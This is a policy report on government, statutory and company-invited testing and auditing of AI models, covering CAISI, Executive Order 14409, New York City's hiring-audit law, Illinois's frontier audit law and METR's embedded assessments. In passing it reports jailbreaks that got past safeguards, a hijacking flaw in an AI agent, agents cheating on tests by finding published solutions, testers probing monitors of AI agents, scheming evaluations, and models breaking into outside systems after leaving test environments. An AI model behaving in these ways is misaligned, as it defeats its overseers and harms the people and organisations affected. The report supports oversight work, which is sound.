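At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes in a network. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network has dropped "safety" from its name too, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

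The network's members mostly work on testing methods. In a pilot exercise in 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1, a model anyone could download, to find out how far small differences in method change the result. This matters if one country is to rely on another's tests. The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. The guidance is not binding, and membership does not entitle an institute to see another's confidential results or access a developer's models.

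### A test before release, step by step

A test begins with an agreement between the institute and the developer. The American institute, now called CAISI, signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these provided for access to major new models before and after release, but not for public transparency about the tests. CAISI announced similar agreements with three more developers on 5 May 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

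The developer gives the testers access to the model, usually over the internet and without handing over its parameters. It may provide several versions, such as one with the safeguards that customers will get and another with few or none. Testers need the first to check how well the safeguards work and the second to measure what the model can do. If a model refuses 99 out of 100 questions about making a pathogen, testers learn little about its knowledge of the subject. The version without safeguards shows what someone could get from the model after stealing it or finding a way round the refusals.

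The institute measures a model's ability by giving it questions and practical tasks, such as breaking into a mock computer system, and comparing its score with those of older models and sometimes of human experts. Specialists test its safeguards by trying to "jailbreak" the model, which means finding prompts that make it answer requests it should refuse. Testers also have to read the records of what the model did, because an AI agent can cheat, for instance by finding a published solution online. CAISI has written about this problem on its research blog.

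After testing, the institute sends its findings to the developer, which may correct a fault, add a safeguard, delay the release or do nothing. The developer may also summarise the findings in the document it publishes with the model. The institute publishes its own account only if the agreement and its political superiors allow it. A good result is not a certificate, and the British institute said from the start that it was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe.

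### What joint tests have found

The British and American institutes published their first joint test in November 2024, of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released in October. The institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards. The most worrying result was that the testers could get round the safeguards in most cases using jailbreaks that were already public. The institutes pointed out that Anthropic might have other protections around the model that they had not tested.

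In December 2024 they published a second test, of OpenAI's o1. The model solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges (45%), while the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). If the challenges are treated as independent trials, the standard error of the difference is about 11 percentage points, so the 10-point gap could easily be chance. o1 also solved three cryptography challenges that none of the other models had solved, which is more telling than the gap in overall scores.

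Neither report describes a change the developer made before release because of the test, but later work did lead to changes. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses a web browser for its customers. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had used early access to learn how the agent worked, but it found the flaws in the released version, so customers were exposed for a short time.

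British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. According to the company, some led to engineering fixes and others to changes in enforcement or in the training of its filters. Anthropic reported that it redesigned part of its safeguards because of a jailbreak the government testers found. These accounts come from the developers, who benefit from appearing responsive, but they are still fairly good evidence because they describe specific faults that the companies could have kept quiet about. They do not show how often a developer received a warning and released the model anyway.

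### What Executive Order 14409 says

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that gave the security agencies the main role in American testing. Section 3 gave them and the Treasury 60 days to set up two things.

The order required the agencies to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to choose a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify under the order.

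The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. They might include companies that run power grids or banks, which could use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get access to it. The public release may come after the release to partners.

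David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, said the period had originally been 90 days. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* reported his view that shortening it would let companies take part without delaying releases. He added that the government would review only models that were a real advance in cyber ability, not every new version.

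The last part of section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use section 3 to create a licence. The clause does not bind Congress or remove any power the government has from other sources.

That same month, the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to a new model, Claude Fable 5, and the company shut it off. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar called it the first known case of its kind. Officials feared that users could get around the safeguards meant to prevent cyberattacks and assistance with biological weapons. The United States can therefore, at least in practice, get a model withdrawn. But the White House acted by directive after the model's release, not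 through the voluntary testing framework, which did not yet exist.

### How the order works in practice

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but did not publish it or say when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

The best public account of the framework's contents comes from people who described the White House's meetings with companies the next day. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with restricted employee access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several offices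 take part. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to correct a serious fault.

The framework excludes open models, whose parameters anyone can download. This is a significant gap because their release is irreversible. The practical reason for excluding them is that the government's restrictions on access would make little sense once a model was public, but testing them before release would still be possible.

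CAISI has a smaller role in this arrangement than before. The order mentions only its parent agency, whose director is one of several officials to be consulted. Even so, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says the centre plays a role in testing under the framework. It also relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

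| | Agreements with CAISI | Framework under Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | CAISI | The NSA director decides which models are covered; several offices carry out the review |
| Risks tested | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | The order specifies cyber ability |
| Models | Those of developers that sign | Closed, state-of-the-art models of developers that take part |
| Access | Before and after release, under the 2024 agreements | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
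| Secrecy | Unclassified tests, with some results published | Classified benchmark and unpublished framework |

Democrats in Congress were still asking to see the Trump administration's AI testing framework in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. So outsiders cannot tell how many models the government has reviewed, or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

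### Whether CAISI stopped publishing

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect (cited in Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The news worried both Republicans and Democrats. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised it with Cairncross and Kratsios in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

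Despite the pause, on 17 July NIST released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it was released in June. Its general ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The report compares models on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has about a 91% chance.

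CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other open Chinese models. NIST (2026) cautions that this offers limited protection, because people who run an open model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards.

Khanna's letter of 13 August quotes from another evaluation, in which CAISI and the British institute found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In the letter, Khanna also complains that CAISI would not publish its findings on how Chinese models manipulate content, and asks why it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

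In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Reports of a halt are broadly right, but CAISI published at least one assessment after it was told to pause. Both of the evaluations that became known after June concern Chinese models, so an American buyer could not have used them to learn how a new American model had performed.

### Secret knowledge and weak powers

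Government testers can draw on knowledge that few private assessors have. Intelligence agencies know which attacks hostile states use, and weapons laboratories know which details of a weapon's design are dangerous. A company that is not allowed to have this information cannot write a full test for it. Developers also do not pay the government for its assessment, so it has no fee to lose by reporting bad results.

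Keeping the order's benchmark secret helps prevent developers from training their models to score low on it, deliberately or by accident, and attackers from learning which abilities officials fear most. It also prevents outsiders from checking the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so an error might go unnoticed. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. Their staff already work with classified information and do not depend on money from AI developers, but they are funded by the agencies whose methods they would be checking, so they would be more convincing as a check on technical mistakes than on political pressure.

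The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. This seems easy to justify, since early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable and the public cannot tell why one bank or utility gets it and another does not.

Critics of the White House's closer control of CAISI told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen, but the centre's influence inside the government is of little use to outsiders if its findings are never published. The Associated Press contrasted AI with cars, for which government researchers run crash tests, publish the data and set national standards.

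The weakness that Congress could most directly fix is that testing depends on developers' consent. The Congressional Research Service points out that a major developer may decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the danger. Several companies still have good reasons to cooperate. They get free help from experts, and after the Fable 5 directive they may prefer to hear the government's objections before a launch. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. But testing would be most useful for companies that are in a hurry or expect a bad result, and they have the most reason to decline. Companies that take part, including those that signed the White House's voluntary safety accord in September, still make the final decision on release.

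Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed a law that would make reviews compulsory and have the Energy Department run them, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The department already runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has secure computers and people used to handling dangerous information. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a less drastic option, an enlarged centre called "CAISI+" that would stay in the Commerce Department but have its own high-security computing facilities and more specialists. More money would improve the centre's tests but would not give it the right to see a model. A law making reviews compulsory would give it that right, but on its present budget CAISI would have too few people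 to do the reviews well.

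## Independent audits required by law

Legislators can make outside checks compulsory by requiring companies to hire an independent auditor, which avoids the need to staff a government laboratory. New York City enacted such a requirement for hiring software, Local Law 144, in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. In 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly audits of frontier developers.

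### The impact ratio

Local Law 144 forbids employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. These duties fall on the employer, even though the tool's vendor usually holds the model and the training data.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. *The Rules of the City of New York* defines it as the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If the CV-screening tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. US federal agencies use the four-fifths rule, a guideline under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations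 of the two, such as Hispanic women. They do not have to consider age or disability.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.75 can publish it and keep using the tool. But other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected applicant could cite the published ratio in a lawsuit.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss the differences that matter most to applicants, such as who gets an interview. If 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median, the impact ratio for women is 48%/52%, or about 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 60 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 8%/12%, or about 0.67.

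### Why so few employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found that 18 employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

Outsiders cannot tell which employers the law applies to, so the missing audits do not prove that the other employers broke it. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's CV score and the interview 40% each, and references 20%, is therefore exempt, but it would have to commission an audit if it gave the score 50%. Employers decide for themselves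 whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that replied to the researchers said it did not apply to them.

Employers covered by the law have a reason not to publish bad results. The city can fine them $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination case that relied on a bad ratio could cost much more. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. This difference would be expected if employers mostly publish good results, but it does not prove that they do.

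Some employers stopped using AI hiring tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This does not necessarily help applicants, because Local Law 144 does not require an audit of the recruiters who read their CVs instead.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection did little to make employers comply. It relied mainly on complaints, although few applicants can tell whether a tool needed an audit. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department found one problem when it reviewed the audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's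 staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had seldom looked for any. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. Enforcement may become stricter, because by November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

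### What the published audits measured

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*. They found 116 audits by 11 auditors, and 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This result is much less favourable than nine ratios in 386, partly because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if even one is below 0.8.

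Even the good ratios may be unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose the CV-screening tool selected 400 of 1,000 men and 360 of 1,000 women, and another 200 applicants did not state their sex. The auditor leaves out those 200 and reports a ratio of 0.36/0.40, or 0.90. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them all, the ratio would be 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If it selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.17.

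Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

Another weakness is the choice of data. An employer can rely on results that combine several employers' applicants, even if few or none of them applied to that employer. An auditor with too little real data can use test data, and some audits used a random-number generator to score imaginary applicants. Random scores cannot show how the tool treats real people. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" its standards, but Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

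Most of these practices were within the rules. Gerchick and colleagues found employers replacing an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether a tool has improved. They recommend that future laws require a central public collection of audits, a standard format and the preservation of old results.

### What Illinois requires of frontier developers

Illinois's law, SB 315, gives companies less room than New York City's law to decide that they are exempt. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law's text, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), requires audits of companies that meet two numerical tests. A company must have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it and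 its affiliates must have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. A small CV-screening vendor that uses someone else's model would not meet these tests.

From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

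Developers must also hire an outside auditor every year, starting on the same date or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks. Those rules also require developers to publish a report on each new model, regularly send the state a summary of risks from models used inside the company, and be truthful in statements about safety. The auditor must describe material deviations, recommend improvements and assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority.

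The Act does not require the auditor to test a model. If a framework promises that outside biologists will test every model before release, the auditor can ask for their reports and treat a missing report as a deviation from the framework.

Auditors need no licence or accreditation, but they must show that they are competent, including through experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require auditors to read material on its premises and may restrict the notes they take.

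Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must normally say what kind of information it removed and why. Officials can ask for further access to the report, but the Act also permits redactions in what they are shown, so they may never see all of it.

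The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document and failing to follow the company's own framework, so an auditor's account of a deviation could help the state's case. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act, and a bad audit does not block a release. The main pressure on a large developer will probably come from customers, investors and journalists who read the published report.

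### California, New York and Virginia

Illinois took most of its definitions and thresholds from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both laws require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but neither requires an outside audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois audit has "no analog in California or New York law". California's legislature approved yearly audits in an earlier bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

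| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

California and Virginia have focused first on who does the auditing. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two Californian measures from 2026. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards and procedures for organisations that verify AI companies' claims. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could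 license such verifiers, and a bill could follow in early 2027. The coalition is optimistic about these laws, but it campaigns for them and advised legislators on some of them.

### Federal bills and attempts to override state law

Congress has considered both standards for assessors and compulsory reviews. The VET AI Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in 2024, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for people who assess AI systems, but it would not require any company to commission an audit. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would rely on the Energy Department, rather than auditors hired by the developers, for its compulsory reviews.

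Federal politicians have also tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to override it. By November 2026 New York had opened registration for developers under the RAISE Act.

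Supporters of pre-emption reasonably complain about cost, because a developer usually releases the same model throughout the country and several states could require separate audits of the same work. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers would have no legal duty to hire an auditor.

Illinois has tried to avoid duplication. Its emergency management agency can designate federal rules that developers may follow instead of the Act, if those rules require audits at least substantially equivalent to the Act's. The Act also reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago cannot require a separate audit of them.

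### Can audits come before the criteria?

Critics of compulsory audits argue that legislators are demanding them before anyone knows how to do them well. CDT describes assessing AI systems as an open technical and policy challenge, with little agreement about the main risks. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial auditing with no settled equivalent for frontier AI. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) found a similar gap in New York City, where the rules leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

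Supporters of mandatory AI audits argue that the auditing profession will develop once the law creates demand for it. They say few firms will train people for a service that nobody has to buy, and standards committees work better when they have real audits to learn from. American law made audits compulsory for many listed companies in the 1930s, but the accountants' institute adopted formal auditing standards only in the late 1940s. However, those accountants already had state licences and decades of practice in checking company accounts.

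New York City's experience only partly supports the reply. At least 11 auditors produced work under Local Law 144 in its first 16 months, but some of it was nearly worthless. The law gave employers a reason to buy an audit but not to choose a demanding auditor, since a careless one could satisfy the law just as well and was less likely to produce an embarrassing result.

Illinois gives its auditors an easier task, because checking a company's records against its written promises is ordinary audit work. They do not have to decide whether those promises are enough to prevent a catastrophe, which is where the lack of criteria would cause the most difficulty. However, a developer can reduce its chance of a bad report by promising less. The Act limits this somewhat by requiring developers to publish their frameworks and justify material changes, so outsiders can see when a company weakens its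 commitments.

Better criteria could be added later, perhaps from California's working groups. The Illinois agency must send legislators a yearly report that can recommend changes to the Act. The first report is due by 1 January 2029. The Act sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work, so by then legislators may have only one round of audits to learn from.

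## Assessors whom AI companies invite in

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. Several developers already invite assessors voluntarily, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave some assessors much closer access than before. Under these voluntary arrangements, the company chooses the assessors and negotiates with them what they may see and publish.

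### From testing models to examining companies

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The American and British government institutes and three private groups (METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs) tested a later model, o3, according to OpenAI's answers to a survey by the non-profit Future of Life Institute (2025). OpenAI said it gave the private groups early checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training, and then the final candidates for release.

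METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has since moved beyond this kind of test. In January 2025 it argued that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before its developer releases it. For example, the developer's staff may already be using it to write the company's own software, or someone may steal it.

An assessor worried about those dangers has to examine the company as well as the model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies had to approve any non-public facts in the public report. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company is about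 to release a model.

METR has also tested companies' defences from the inside. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and published the results in March 2026. That October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee worked with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The testers found new weaknesses in both exercises. This is good evidence that invited assessors can be useful, because these were specific faults that the companies could fix, and nobody without inside access could have looked for them.

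### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to bring evaluators into the company. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

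Anthropic says it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read this material and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic wants them to be expert in testing frontier models and to be independent, which includes not owning shares in the company they evaluate.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Its *Scheming research* shows that it had already tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for scheming, deception and sabotage in July. Transluce is a non-profit that builds tools for studying how AI systems behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside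 models.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and desks | Embedded in the company, within the agreed scope |
| Scope | Risk assessments, including how far AI is speeding up the company's research | Agreed between OpenAI and the assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish independently |
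| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information; METR can disclose that it did so and whether the findings depend on it | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Delay | METR published its November assessment a week after finishing work at the company | OpenAI can ask for a delay |

French coverage of the Anthropic agreement emphasised the lack of a veto. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, wrote that the company would not be able to silence its evaluators. That is true of their conclusions, but a company can make a conclusion much less persuasive by removing the evidence for it. METR's right to say what depends on redacted material is therefore an important safeguard. METR (2026) had already done something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted version and assessed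 whether the reasons given for the cuts were good.

A delay can also make a finding less useful. A warning about a model's safeguards helps customers most before they adopt the model, and a few months later they may be using its successor.

Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as having access like an employee's, but acknowledges that no standards exist for what they should see or how they should report it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. *Anthropic is funding its own independent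 evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic pays Accenture. METR took no payment for its November assessment.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research and development. If AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, capabilities could improve too fast for safety research or outside checks to keep up. Developers' own staff are best placed to know whether this is happening, but the companies have commercial reasons to keep the details secret.

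Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on it from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

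Other ways of doing the analysis gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for how much. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thought this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

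Access to unreleased models made a difference to this result, because their scores make it hard to argue that there was one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace. Someone who looked only at public models could make that argument, as the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called this a guess with substantial uncertainty. Taken literally, it means Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI, instead of 2 times.

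### What Anthropic removed

METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, since they could use an account of what speeds up AI research. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

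Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not all have pointed the same way. METR saw no obstacle that would stop progress from accelerating further, but outsiders can't check this because its analysis of possible bottlenecks is also redacted.

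There is some reason to trust METR's judgement here because, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

### The gap in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its own models. The second, which is 186 pages long, came out on 14 August 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises its ratings. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", as it had in February, but with less confidence.

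In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR also read the private version, whose central estimate of the speedup was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

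In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have contributed to the decision, but Anthropic did not say so.

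This was METR's second public disagreement with Anthropic in six months. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the February report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research. Public disagreement is better evidence of an assessor's independence than any contract. Little was at stake for Anthropic in either disagreement, though, because both sides still considered the risk low in November. The agreements have not yet been tested by a case in which an assessor thinks a company should cancel a profitable launch.

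### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
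- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Recent incidents prompted the clause about breaking into other systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. If a developer installed software to block such attempts, the internal team could stage a harmless break-in to see whether the software detects it. The external auditor could repeat the test in a way the company did not expect, and check whether staff had investigated earlier alarms.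 The board committee would have to ask why if staff had not investigated them.

Banks use a similar structure. It makes sense because the people who run a control are bad judges of whether it works, and a board that hears only from managers may never learn of a fault. But the accord leaves the details of the third layer to the companies. Desai points out that it does not define who is qualified to do the assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore claim to comply whether it brought in six specialists for eleven weeks or paid the consultancy that designed its controls to approve them.

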